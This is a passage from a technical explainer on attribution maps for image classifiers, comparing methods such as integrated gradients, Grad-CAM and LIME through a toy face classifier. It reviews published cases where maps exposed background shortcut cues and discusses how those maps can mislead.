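over the altered pictures *z*. The factor π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) gives more weight to pictures that differ little from the original, where *D* is the distance between them. To keep the explanation short, LIME also limits the number of segments that *g* may use. The fitted weights are the attributions.

If the face and the wall are the only segments, Anna's photograph has four versions. The score is 1 with both visible, 0.1 with only the face, 0.9 with only the wall, and 0 with neither. A linear model with weights of 0.1 for the face and 0.9 for the wall fits all four exactly, so the factor π makes no difference here.

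What replaces a hidden segment can matter a great deal. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes how LIME can also fill a hidden segment with its own average colour, which would leave a plain blue wall blue.

### Why the methods disagree

| Method | What the number means | Face | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | effect of a small change | 0.1 | 0.3 |
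| Gradient times input | contribution, judged from the gradient at this picture | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Integrated gradients | contribution relative to a baseline | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| LRP | portion of the score passed back | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Grad-CAM | strength of label-raising patterns at each place | 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.9 or 0.6 |
| Occlusion | fall in the score when hidden | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| LIME | weight in a fitted linear model | 0.1 | 0.9 |

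Gradient saliency differs from most other attribution methods because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments, one that returns 1.05 dollars for each dollar invested and another that returns 10. Someone who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second gets back 105,000 and 10,000 dollars respectively. The total is more sensitive to an extra dollar in the second investment, but the first contributed most of the money.

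The gradient also depends on the feature's units. If the background feature took the values +1 and −1 instead of +3 and −3, a weight of 0.9 would leave every photograph's score unchanged. The wall's gradient would rise from 0.3 to 0.9, but its contribution would still be 0.9. The contribution better explains why the model called this photograph "Anna".

Agreement among the contribution methods is less reassuring than it looks. Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, the ε rule of LRP and occlusion of single features all give the same result on a linear model if the baseline is zero. In such a model, each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of the other features' values, so there is only one sensible way to divide the score. When features interact, assigning one number to each feature cannot give the correct effect of hiding every possible combination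 of them.

Turning the score into a probability is enough to break the agreement. Suppose longer training has raised the weights to 1 and 3, so that Anna's score is 10 and her probability exceeds 99.99 percent. Applied to that probability, the methods give these results:

| Method | Face | Wall | Wall's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.00005 | 0.0004 | 90% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.05 | 0.45 | 90% |
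| Occlusion | 0.00008 | 0.27 | 99.97% |

The gradient is close to zero because the probability has levelled off. Occlusion assigns the face almost no importance because the wall alone keeps the probability above 99.9 percent. Simonyan et al. and Selvaraju et al. avoid this problem by explaining the score before the network converts it into a probability.

Other interactions are harder to resolve. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a score equal to the smaller of two features, with values of 1 and 3, the same as those of Anna's face and wall. A model with this score identifies Anna only when both cues are present. Integrated gradients from zero gives the face 1 and the wall 0, because the face has the smaller value all along the path. Occlusion gives each of them 1, because hiding either brings the score to 0. A third method, from cost-sharing theory, averages over the orders in which the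 features could be added and gives each 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among these answers is somewhat subjective. For someone looking for a spurious cue, the integrated-gradients answer is the most dangerous, because it gives the wall no credit even though the model needs it to identify Anna.

### What changes in a real network

A real photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and the methods differ in how finely they divide it. Gradients, integrated gradients and LRP can score every pixel, but their maps are often speckled. Grad-CAM scores a grid of only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide, and a block at the edge of Anna's head contains both hair and wall.

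With occlusion, the user chooses the size of the patch that hides part of the image, and smaller isn't always better. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map singled out the main subject only when the grey patches were large. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) shows the same problem with a classifier that relies on a watermark. Small patches fail to reveal the watermark because hiding one bit of it leaves the rest visible. They would be even worse at revealing reliance on a background wall, since a small patch hides hardly any of it.

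Whether a method keeps the sign matters most on photographs the classifier gets wrong. When Anna stands in front of the beige wall, her face contributes 0.1 to the score for "Anna" and the wall contributes −0.9, so the model labels her "Ben". Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. If the two cues have separate feature maps, its map for "Anna" shows only her face, and its map for "Ben" shows only the wall, which caused the mistake. A developer investigating an error should therefore make a map for the label the model gave as well as for the correct one. Methods that keep the sign can also get it wrong. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods often did so on Inception V3, a large image network, which adds to the speckle.

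Grad-CAM also requires a choice of layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise between capturing meaningful patterns and preserving their location. Maps from earlier layers were much worse at separating one label from another.

Attribution methods vary widely in how much computation they need per picture. Gradient saliency and LRP take one forward and one backward pass, Grad-CAM takes slightly less, and integrated gradients takes one pair of passes for each of its 20 to 300 steps. Occlusion runs the classifier once for every position of the patch. A 16 by 16 pixel patch on a 224 by 224 picture requires 196 runs without overlap, or 2,809 if the patch moves four pixels at a time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception network with LIME. Computers are faster now, but LIME still needs many more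 runs than a gradient does.

The great advantage of the slow methods is that they work without access to the network's weights. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) distinguishes gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM, which need the internal parameters, from LIME, which treats the model as a black box but takes longer to compute and gives approximate results. Occlusion also needs only the model's outputs. An outside tester who can submit pictures to a commercial product but sees only its scores, like the journalists who tested Retorio's software, would have to use LIME or occlusion.

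Because they use a network's internals, some methods are also sensitive to details that don't affect its output. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that give the same output for every input but get different attributions from LRP. The two versions of Anna's Grad-CAM map are another example.

### The background share

A map of one photograph is easy to look at, but comparing models or crops takes a number. The background share is the fraction of the total attribution that falls outside the person. Let *m* be a segmentation mask that is 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere, and let *A* be the attribution of each pixel. Then

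background share = Σ (1 − *m*) × |*A*| / Σ |*A*|

For Anna's photograph, the share is 0.9/1 = 90 percent with gradient times input and 0.3/0.4 = 75 percent with gradient saliency.

In the simple model, the background's share of the contributions predicts what a background swap would do, because the label flips whenever the background supplies more than half of a matching picture's score. The background's share of the gradients doesn't predict this. With weights of 0.2 for the face and 0.1 for the wall, the wall's gradient share is only 33 percent, but the wall contributes 0.3 of a score of 0.5, or 60 percent. The classifier would still label Anna as Ben in front of the beige wall. In a real network, neither share guarantees a particular result, so the swap still has to be run.

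The formula takes absolute values, as *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) does in a similar measure. That paper computes the ratio for each picture and then averages the ratios, so that pictures with large attributions do not dominate. It also warns against numerical comparison with another of its measures, which has the same name but a different definition. Published shares may also differ in definition, so readers should check how each was computed before comparing them.

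A common alternative counts only positive attributions, as in the localisation score of *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). That score is undefined if a picture has no positive attributions. For the photograph of Anna in front of the beige wall, the background share based on absolute values is 90 percent for both the "Anna" and "Ben" labels. If only positive values are counted, the share is 0 percent for "Anna" and 100 percent for "Ben".

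#### Correcting for area

A large background gets a large share of the total attribution even if the classifier gives it no special weight. Suppose Anna covers 16,000 pixels of a 200 by 200 pixel portrait and the background covers the other 24,000. If the absolute attributions add up to 30 on Anna and 70 on the background, the background's share is 70 percent, but a map with the same value everywhere would give it 60 percent. The ratio is 70/60 = 1.17, so the average background pixel has 17 percent more attribution than the average pixel of the whole picture.

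Now suppose a tight crop leaves only 20 percent background, and that the background share of the new map is 40 percent.

| | Whole portrait | Tight crop |
|---|---|---|
| Background's part of the area | 60% | 20% |
| Background share | 70% | 40% |
| Share divided by area | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Average background pixel divided by average person pixel | 1.56 | 2.67 |

The crop has reduced the background's total role, but what remains of the background counts for more per pixel.

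Both corrections have precedents. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, compares the relevance inside a stretch of frames with the share it would get if relevance were spread evenly. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) uses an outside–inside ratio that accounts for the number of pixels in each region, as in the last row of the table.

The correction can also hide the problem it is meant to measure. In the earlier ten-pixel picture, one pixel is face and nine are wall. Training gave all ten pixels the same weight, so each has an attribution of 0.1. The background has 90 percent of the attribution and 90 percent of the area, so the corrected value is 1, which looks harmless. Yet this classifier labels Anna "Ben" as soon as she stands in front of the beige wall. The uncorrected share is the better guide to whether the background can decide the label, while the corrected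 value is better for judging whether the background gets more attribution than its size would explain.

#### Outliers and comparisons

A few extreme pixels can dominate summed attribution scores. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) found that this alone made the plain gradient appear to be the best method for one network when attribution was summed inside a box around the object. The paper therefore counts pixels instead. For a box of *n* pixels, it reports the fraction of the *n* highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the box. The same count works for the background. Google PAIR's version takes the top 0.5 percent of gradient values and reports how many fall in the rectangle around a suspected cue.

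Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, argue that a region's average attribution depends on the method, the data and the model, and can be interpreted only by comparison with another region or another model. For Anna and Ben, a useful comparison would be a second classifier trained on pictures of both people in front of both walls. If 40 percent of its attribution falls on the background, compared with 70 percent for the original classifier on the same photographs and with the same method, the difference is more informative than either figure alone.

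### Clustering many maps

An average share can hide a cue that matters in only some of the pictures. Looking at every map would reveal it, but nobody wants to inspect ten thousand of them. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced, sorts the maps into groups so that a person has to look at only a few of each kind. Its steps are:

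1. Compute an LRP map for each picture of interest, for example all pictures of one person.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the rest and makes it statistically easier.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to find groups that are clearly separate.
5. Inspect those groups, if useful with a two-dimensional plot in which similar maps lie close together.

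Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, spell out the clustering. The similarity between two maps *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ can be

*s*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

with the value set to zero for pairs that are not near neighbours. From the matrix *S* of all similarities, they form *L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *D* holds each map's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues give each map a short list of coordinates, and an ordinary clustering method then groups the maps by those.

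Suppose a larger network recognises Anna by the wall in two photographs and by her face in two others. Each map is reduced to two numbers, the first for the face and the second for the wall: (0.10, 0.90), (0.15, 0.85), (0.85, 0.15) and (0.90, 0.10). With σ = 0.2, the two wall maps have a similarity of 0.94, as do the two face maps, while every similarity between a wall map and a face map is below 0.00001. If each map's similarity to itself is left out, the eigenvalues of *L* are almost exactly 0, 0, 2 and 2. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

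SpRAy clusters attribution maps because clustering the photographs would separate blue walls from beige ones whether or not the classifier used wall color. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) clusters both the images and their maps, so a researcher can compare differences between the images with differences in how the classifier used them.

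SpRAy's main weakness here is that it relies on differences between maps. In the original data set, the wall dominates all ten of Anna's photographs, so all ten maps look alike and form one group. The eigenvalues would show no jump, and the developer would still have to look at the average map to notice the wall. SpRAy is more useful when a cue appears in only some of the pictures, such as the source tag on about a fifth of the horse photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined.

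With thousands of people instead of two, even reading each person's eigenvalues takes too long. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* automates this step by computing a score τ for each label. The method clusters the label's maps in several ways, measures how far apart the groups are relative to the spread within them, and averages the results. A reviewer then starts with the labels that have the highest τ. If the classifier recognizes someone by the same wall in every picture, that person's label would probably not be among them.

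SpRAy is also sensitive to position. Hinns and Martens point out that a watermark that appears in different corners would probably produce several groups instead of one. A lampshade that appears on Anna's left in some pictures and on her right in others could do the same. Delzer and Bender suggest clustering the relevances of a deeper layer, where different patterns tend to occupy different channels. This can also separate cues that overlap in the picture, such as the texture of a background and a colour cast over the whole image. In their experiments, SpRAy still struggled with complex features and very small groups.

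### Tabulating attribution by segment

Segment Attribution Tables, the method that Hinns and Martens propose, group attribution by what a region shows instead of by where it lies. A segmentation model first marks named regions in each picture, such as "eyes", "hair", "wall" and "lamp". For a segment with mask *M*ᵢ covering *Z*ᵢ pixels, the table records the average attribution

*ā*ᵢ = (1/*Z*ᵢ) Σ (*M*ᵢ ⊙ *A*)

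and then takes its absolute value. Taking the absolute value only after averaging lets opposite signs within a segment cancel. A wall whose pixels are half +0.01 and half −0.01 gets 0 in the table, although it would add to the background share as defined above. The table also ranks the segments within each picture, which makes it easier to combine pictures whose maps have different scales.

There are two ways to average a segment's attribution over pictures, and they can rank segments differently. Suppose a lamp is visible in two of Anna's ten photographs, with an average attribution of 0.05 in each, and her eyes are visible in all ten, with 0.02 in each. Relative aggregation averages only over the pictures that contain the segment, so the lamp gets 0.05 and ranks above the eyes. Absolute aggregation counts a missing segment as zero, so the lamp gets 0.01 and ranks below them. The relative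 figure is better for finding rare spurious cues, but it needs to be read together with the number of pictures behind it.

Because the table averages attribution per pixel, it can hide the contribution of a large background, as the area-corrected share does. In the ten-pixel picture, the face and the wall would both get 0.1, although the wall supplies nine tenths of the score. Hinns and Martens also record each segment's size and total attribution, and the total better shows how much a large plain background contributes.

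The table can only list what the segmentation model finds. In their main experiments, Hinns and Martens gave that model twelve names per class, which they chose by editing suggestions from ChatGPT. A developer who doesn't think of the lamp may never see a row for it. Some cues have no outline to segment. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". LIME can't show that the tone of the whole picture matters by making some segments visible and hiding others. A camera's noise pattern, or a faint blue tint over both Anna and her wall, would be just as hard to put in a table of segments.

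## Background cues that explanations have found

An attribution map can suggest that a classifier relies on the background. Confirming this requires a further test, such as hiding the background or trying pictures in which the background is associated with the wrong label. Not all published cases include such a test.

### Snow behind the wolves

In the best-known case, Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training pictures of huskies and wolves so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a linear classifier on features from an early layer of a pretrained Inception network. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

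In "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, to test whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered the same questions after seeing the ten pictures with LIME explanations. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

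| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before seeing the explanations, 17 students distrusted the classifier but only 12 named snow, so at least five distrusted it without having found the cue. Afterwards, at least one student named snow but still trusted the classifier.

The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Some students may have spotted the snow because they got a second look, although that seems unlikely to account for a rise from 12 to 25. Snow is also easy to recognise once a map marks it, which would not be true of a camera's noise pattern.

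The maps helped the students, but the evidence that the classifier used snow comes from the 60 further pictures. A developer who finds a blue wall highlighted in Anna's map has weaker evidence, because nobody deliberately made the wall a cue and there may be no pictures of her taken anywhere else to test the classifier on.

### Age and gender in the Adience photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation to face classifiers without planted cues. They used Adience, which contains 26,580 everyday photographs of 2,284 people, each labelled with a gender and one of eight age groups. They compared four convolutional networks. Some started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet or on IMDB-WIKI, a set of 523,051 labelled face pictures from IMDb and Wikipedia. The table gives accuracies in percent for networks trained on two differently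 aligned versions of the photographs at once.

| Network | Pretraining | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdienceNet | none | 53.6 | 89.0 |
| CaffeNet | none | 54.3 | 88.8 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 52.8 | 90.6 |
| GoogleNet | none | 56.2 | 89.7 |
| GoogleNet | ImageNet | 58.5 | 91.7 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 56.5 | 92.6 |
| VGG-16 | IMDB-WIKI | 62.8 | 92.2 |

Of the two VGG-16 networks for age, the one pretrained on faces had relevance maps that concentrated on facial features. The one pretrained only on ImageNet was more prone to assign relevance to background elements and clothing.

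This finding is weak by itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues judged it by eye from example maps, without computing a background share or changing any backgrounds. The face-pretrained network was 6.3 points more accurate, which is consistent with irrelevant features misleading the other network. A simpler explanation is that the face-pretrained network had already been trained to estimate age on half a million faces from IMDB-WIKI. For gender, where training in age estimation is less useful, it did slightly worse than the network pretrained on ImageNet alone. Clothing may not be a spurious cue here, since a toddler's clothes are real evidence of age.

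The maps also showed that a GoogleNet gender classifier trained from random weights relied on isolated features: eyebrows and lips for women, and the nose, chin and uncovered ears for men. A GoogleNet classifier pretrained on ImageNet used larger parts of the face.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also trained networks on one of the two versions of Adience and tested them on the other. One version only rotates each picture until the face is level, while the other also warps the face to fit a standard layout, which tends to stretch it vertically and gives some children oddly shaped heads. GoogleNet's accuracy, in percent, changed as follows.

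| Task | Training version | From random weights | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | rotated | 88.9 → 86.0 | 91.6 → 90.0 |
| Gender | warped | 87.9 → 83.5 | 91.0 → 89.6 |
| Age | rotated | 53.3 → 46.4 | 57.4 → 53.6 |
| Age | warped | 54.3 → 44.6 | 56.2 → 49.4 |

The pretrained network lost less in all four comparisons. This supports the interpretation of the maps, because a classifier that depends on a few isolated features should lose more when their shapes change. But the swap reshapes the whole picture, so it cannot confirm that lips or ears in particular were responsible. It also keeps each person in front of the same background, so it does not test the claim about background and clothing.

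### Lipstick, glasses and hair

Two later studies summarise Grad-CAM maps over thousands of faces. They report cues on or near the face, such as lipstick and hair colour, rather than background cues. Their methods would also apply to backgrounds, and the studies include some of the more careful attempts to check what a map seems to show.

In *FaceX*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) average the attribution within each of 19 regions. One is the background, and the other 18 are parts of the face and body, clothing or accessories. To test the method, they selected pictures from CelebA so that a chosen attribute matched the label 99 percent of the time. In the lipstick set, for example, 99 percent of the women wore lipstick and 99 percent of the men did not. They trained a classifier on each set, applied it to test pictures without this correlation, and ranked the regions by average attribution.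 A rank of 1 means that the region with the planted cue had the highest average.

| Planted cue | Rank in gender classifier | Rank in age classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1 | 1 |
| Smile | 1 | 1 |
| Necklace | 2 | 1 |
| Blond hair | 3 | 2 |
| Earrings | 5 | 1 |
| Eyeglasses | 6 | 3 |

The ranks look good for lipstick and smiles, but a low rank is hard to interpret. When eyeglasses came sixth for gender, the highest-ranked regions were the eyes, eyebrows and nose. The classifier may have used the glasses, with the blurry map spreading the attribution around them, or it may have hardly used them. Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge that a planted cue need not be the one a network relies on most, but they had no better standard for scoring the method. Comparing the classifier's accuracy on men with and without glasses would have helped to show whether it used them.

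A high rank can be ambiguous too, because men's and women's lips differ even without lipstick. The method therefore also shows the image patches with the most attribution in each region. Lips ranked first in a gender classifier trained on ordinary CelebA pictures, with nothing planted, but thirteenth in one trained on FairFace, a collection balanced by gender and race. The training data affected how much the lips mattered, although the two collections differ in more than lipstick.

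Sarridis and colleagues also planted two cues at a time. In 11 of 12 tests, one of the two regions ranked first, but both ranked in the top three in only four. When blond hair and smiling were both tied to gender, one region ranked first and the other eleventh. Models tend to learn little about a second cue once an easy one predicts the label, so a developer who finds one cue in a map can't conclude that the data contains no others.

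Like other per-pixel averages, the ranking can understate the role of a large plain background.

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, instead measure how far two maps overlap. They scale each map so that its values add up to 1. If the scaled maps are *M*₁ and *M*₂, the overlap is

Σ *M*₁*M*₂ / Σ ((*M*₁ + *M*₂)/2)²

The overlap is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no area in common. One of the maps can be a mask that marks a region. If each mask is a single cell, Anna's map, with 0.1 on her face and 0.9 on the wall, has an overlap of 0.99 with a mask of the wall and 0.20 with a mask of her face.

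They first checked the measure on a real background cue, using Waterbirds. They trained 20 networks at each of several levels of agreement between bird and background. As agreement in training rose from 50 to 100 percent, the maps moved off the bird, and their overlap with it fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Accuracy in the worst-performing group of test pictures fell from 81 to 21 percent over the same range. Overlap fell by about two fifths and accuracy by about three quarters, so the drop in overlap understates the loss of accuracy.

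Serianni and colleagues trained networks to predict 40 CelebA attributes and compared the map for each one with the map for "male". The overlap was highest for lipstick, at 0.94, and lowest for black hair, at 0.63. The lipstick maps covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, which suggests that the networks partly inferred lipstick from gender. Sarridis and colleagues planted the reverse shortcut, in which the classifier inferred gender from lipstick. Serianni and colleagues left out the background when they compared the CelebA maps with masks of particular regions, so that comparison could not have revealed a background cue.

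A suspicious map needs checking. For example, the maps for eyeglasses and "male" had an overlap of 0.86, although the correlation between the two attributes was only 0.26. Serianni and colleagues trained some gender classifiers only on faces with glasses and others only on faces without them. On faces with glasses, the gender maps moved from the eyes to the mouth. The researchers concluded that the original networks had used different features for gender and glasses, but that these features lay in the same place. The maps could not distinguish them because maps record only locations.

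They also compared blond hair with wavy hair. Both have similar correlations with "male", but the maps for blond hair overlapped more with the gender maps, at 0.72 against 0.65 for wavy hair. They then resampled the training pictures to weaken the correlation with gender in steps. The overlap fell along with the correlation for wavy hair but hardly changed for blond hair. They attribute this to an unlabelled third factor that links blond hair to gender, which they did not identify.

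The evidence on hair still comes from maps, not from changing people's hair colour and checking whether the prediction changes. *SHORTKIT-ML* offers some support from another approach, applying 13 shortcut-detection methods to CelebA. Ten methods flagged a shortcut between gender and blond hair, and the count was the same for heavy make-up and for the label "attractive". These results support a dependence on gender but do not identify the part of the picture responsible.

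### Spoof detection with and without the background

For some face tasks, the background contains legitimate evidence. Spoof detectors protect face recognition systems by rejecting printed photographs, laptop screens and paper masks held up to the camera. The edge of the paper or a reflection on the screen reveals the attack, but a tight face crop can remove both.

In *Myope Models*, Neto, Sequeira and Cardoso (2021) compared detectors trained on cropped faces with detectors trained on full pictures. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a detector misses attacks as often as it rejects genuine users. On NUAA, a dataset of 15 people, a standard network's equal error rate fell from 2.91 percent on crops to zero on full pictures. On ROSE-Youtu, with 20 people and seven kinds of attack, they also trained a network to name the kind of attack. Keeping the background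 lowered its equal error rate by as much as 81 percent, and their best result was 0.2 percent.

They then inspected maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. The background mattered for some kinds of attack but not others. They took this as a sign that the network used the background only when necessary.

The comparison with crops confirms that the background helped, which the maps alone could not have done. It is harder to tell whether it helped through cues that will recur in future attacks. A laptop's frame will recur, but a curtain that happened to hang behind the attackers in one laboratory will not, and both would lower the error on test pictures from the same collection. On ROSE-Youtu, Neto and colleagues used ten people for training and the other ten for testing, but this doesn't rule out a coincidental cue if both groups sat in the same rooms. Separate maps of the laptop frame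 and the curtain would at least show which to investigate.

### Deepfake detectors

In *TalkingHeadBench*, Xiong, Patel and colleagues (2025) found signs that detectors of deepfakes, which are synthetic videos of people, rely on the background. They collected 2,994 fake videos of talking heads and 2,312 real ones, then tested seven detectors. At a setting that allows 1 percent false alarms, the most accurate detector, TALL, caught 98 percent of test videos from the generator EMOPortraits when its training data included fakes from that generator. It caught only 48 percent when they left EMOPortraits out of training and also tested on new people.

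Many of the new errors were on videos that TALL had previously classified correctly with high confidence. It now missed 72 (38 percent) of the 188 EMOPortraits fakes it had detected with at least 90 percent confidence. For another generator, LivePortrait, it missed only 5 of 168.

Grad-CAM maps of TALL's errors on EMOPortraits concentrated on the background, both for fakes it accepted and for real videos it rejected. Xiong and colleagues therefore attribute the errors to background cues, probably learned from biased training data. In one correct detection, the map highlighted the neck, where EMOPortraits often leaves visible distortions. Even when the training data included all six main generators, the maps for EMOPortraits and Hallo2 lay mostly around the head instead of on the face.

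They did not hide or replace the backgrounds, so the maps are the only direct evidence for their explanation. The detector may have found few signs of forgery in a convincing synthetic face, so attribution to the background could be a result of the difficulty of detection rather than its cause. A background cue is still plausible because the fakes began as portraits from a photograph collection, while the real videos came from two video collections, and their backgrounds may differ for reasons unrelated to forgery. However, some generators also warp the background, and a detector that responds to the warping is using valid evidence of forgery.

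In *RoboFake*, Chen and Xu (2026) ran a masking test on six public deepfake detectors. They applied the detectors to 39 clips of a physical robot with a moving face and to 13 synthetic clips of the same robot speaking the same sentences. A detector of synthetic video should score the synthetic clips higher. They measured this by AUC, where a value below 0.5 means that the filmed frames tended to score higher.

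They greyed out either the centre of each picture, leaving the background, or everything else, leaving the face. With only the background visible, four of the detectors separated the two kinds of clip almost perfectly (AUCs of 0.98 to 1.00). With only the face visible, three of those four tended to score the physical robot as more fake than the synthetic one (AUCs between 0.15 and 0.38).

The result is particularly clear for one detector, SRM, whose AUC was at least 0.85 on the full pictures but 0.38 on the face alone. The background must have supplied most of the correct ranking. Its link to synthesis is not purely coincidental, because the generator rendered it along with the face, but the same detector could fail on a forged face in a real room.

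Chen and Xu got the opposite result when they compared the physical robot with real people. The background alone gave AUCs of at most 0.61, while the face alone gave 0.84 to 0.95. So whether a detector relies on the background can depend on which pictures it has to tell apart. The exact figures may not hold for other videos, because the clips show one robot speaking only three sentences and the grey areas don't resemble anything in the detectors' training data.

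### Muscle mass from a portrait

Fuchs, Abdulnazar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning analysis suggests a facial image signal associated with low muscle mass*, looked for signs of low muscle mass in photographs of the faces of 255 people, many of them with liver disease. They photographed everyone from the front against a uniform background. Their final system combined four networks, each given a different version or part of the face. In a test on 51 people, it detected 33 of the 35 with low muscle mass but also flagged 8 of the 16 with normal muscle mass.

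They computed Grad-CAM maps for the network that received the whole face. On average, 61.1 percent of the attribution fell outside an approximate outline of the face, and 48.1 percent fell in the outer tenth of the picture. If "outer tenth" means a strip along each side that is a tenth of the picture wide, the strips cover 36 percent of the area, so the edges received somewhat more attribution than they would if it were spread evenly.

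They then altered the pictures this network received, kept the scores of the other three networks fixed, and counted how many of the system's 51 decisions changed.

| Change to the picture | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Converting it to greyscale | 10 |
| Cropping it 10 percent tighter | 8 |
| Hiding the area around the eyes | 8 |
| Hiding the cheeks | 7 |
| Hiding the background | 6 |
| Hiding the temples | 5 |
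| Hiding the outer border | 3 |

The test confirms that the system depended on the background to some extent, but it does not show that the background mattered most, as the maps might suggest. Hiding the area around the eyes changed more decisions than hiding the background did, even though that area had only 5.5 percent of the attribution. With 51 people, a difference of two decisions could easily be chance. The count also leaves out score changes too small to alter a decision, and hiding part of a picture can disturb a network simply because the altered picture looks unusual.

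Greyscale had the largest effect, which a map of locations could not have shown. The network may have used skin colour, which liver disease can change, or the colour of the light. Maps that look reassuring also need careful interpretation. *A Facial Foundation Model for Clinical Biomarker Prediction and Real‐World Mobile Deployment* describes Grad-CAM maps concentrated on facial regions as preliminary evidence that its model uses relevant features, but cautions that they do not establish a causal link.

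The muscle-mass data could have contained many such cues. The hospital had measured muscle mass by different methods, and 85 percent of the people examined by MRI had low muscle mass, but only 14 percent of those examined by a type of X-ray scan did. Any visible difference between these groups, or between the occasions when staff photographed them, could have helped a network predict the label. Fuchs and colleagues also built a simple model that used only age, sex, body mass index, disease group and type of scan, without photographs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 84 percent, compared with 71 percent for the best of three earlier photograph-based networks on the same 51 people.

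## When an attribution map misleads

Suppose an attribution map of Anna's photograph is bright on the blue wall and dim on her face. A developer who concludes from it that the classifier relies on a spurious cue is assuming three things:

1. The map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the classifier computed.
2. The highlighted region carries a cue, meaning that it helps to predict the label.
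3. The cue will fail on the photographs the classifier meets in use.

All three are true of the two-weight model if Anna and Ben later appear in other rooms. With a real network, any of them can be false while the map looks the same.

### A baseline with the wall's colour

Integrated gradients measures contributions relative to a baseline, so a baseline with the wall's shade of blue gives every wall pixel an attribution of zero. In the two-weight model, a baseline with a face feature of 0 and a background feature of 3 gives the face 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1 and the wall 0.3 × (3 − 3) = 0. The background's share of the attribution drops from 90 percent to zero, although the classifier hasn't changed. The completeness check doesn't catch this, because the attributions still add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

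Black baselines are common, and they would give almost no attribution to black studio backdrops, which are also common. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the same problem in photographs of skin. Black is strongly associated with melanoma, but a black baseline would give a dark lesion almost no attribution. A white or grey baseline causes the same problem for white or grey pixels.

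Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline's score is near zero. This check would rule out the blue baseline, which scores 0.9 for "Anna". Another remedy, expected gradients, averages attributions over many baselines taken from the data set. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) recommends it because no single colour is then unimportant by definition. With Anna's and Ben's photographs as baselines, half the baselines' background features are 3 and half are −3, and the wall's attribution returns to 0.9.

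The choice of baseline also affects the tests meant to show which maps are faithful. In a deletion test, a program replaces pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records how fast the predicted probability falls. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) ran this test on 200 pictures of hand signs, replacing pixels with a blurred version of the picture. The area under the probability curve was 0.081 when pixels were replaced in Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 when they were replaced in random order, so the maps did find pixels that mattered. The same test would work badly for Anna's wall, because a blurred blue wall is still blue. Picard, Boissin and colleagues argue in *Back to the Baseline* (2025) that any replacement will favour some attribution methods over others.

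### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

A map that stays the same when the network's weights change can't be evidence of what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

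Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

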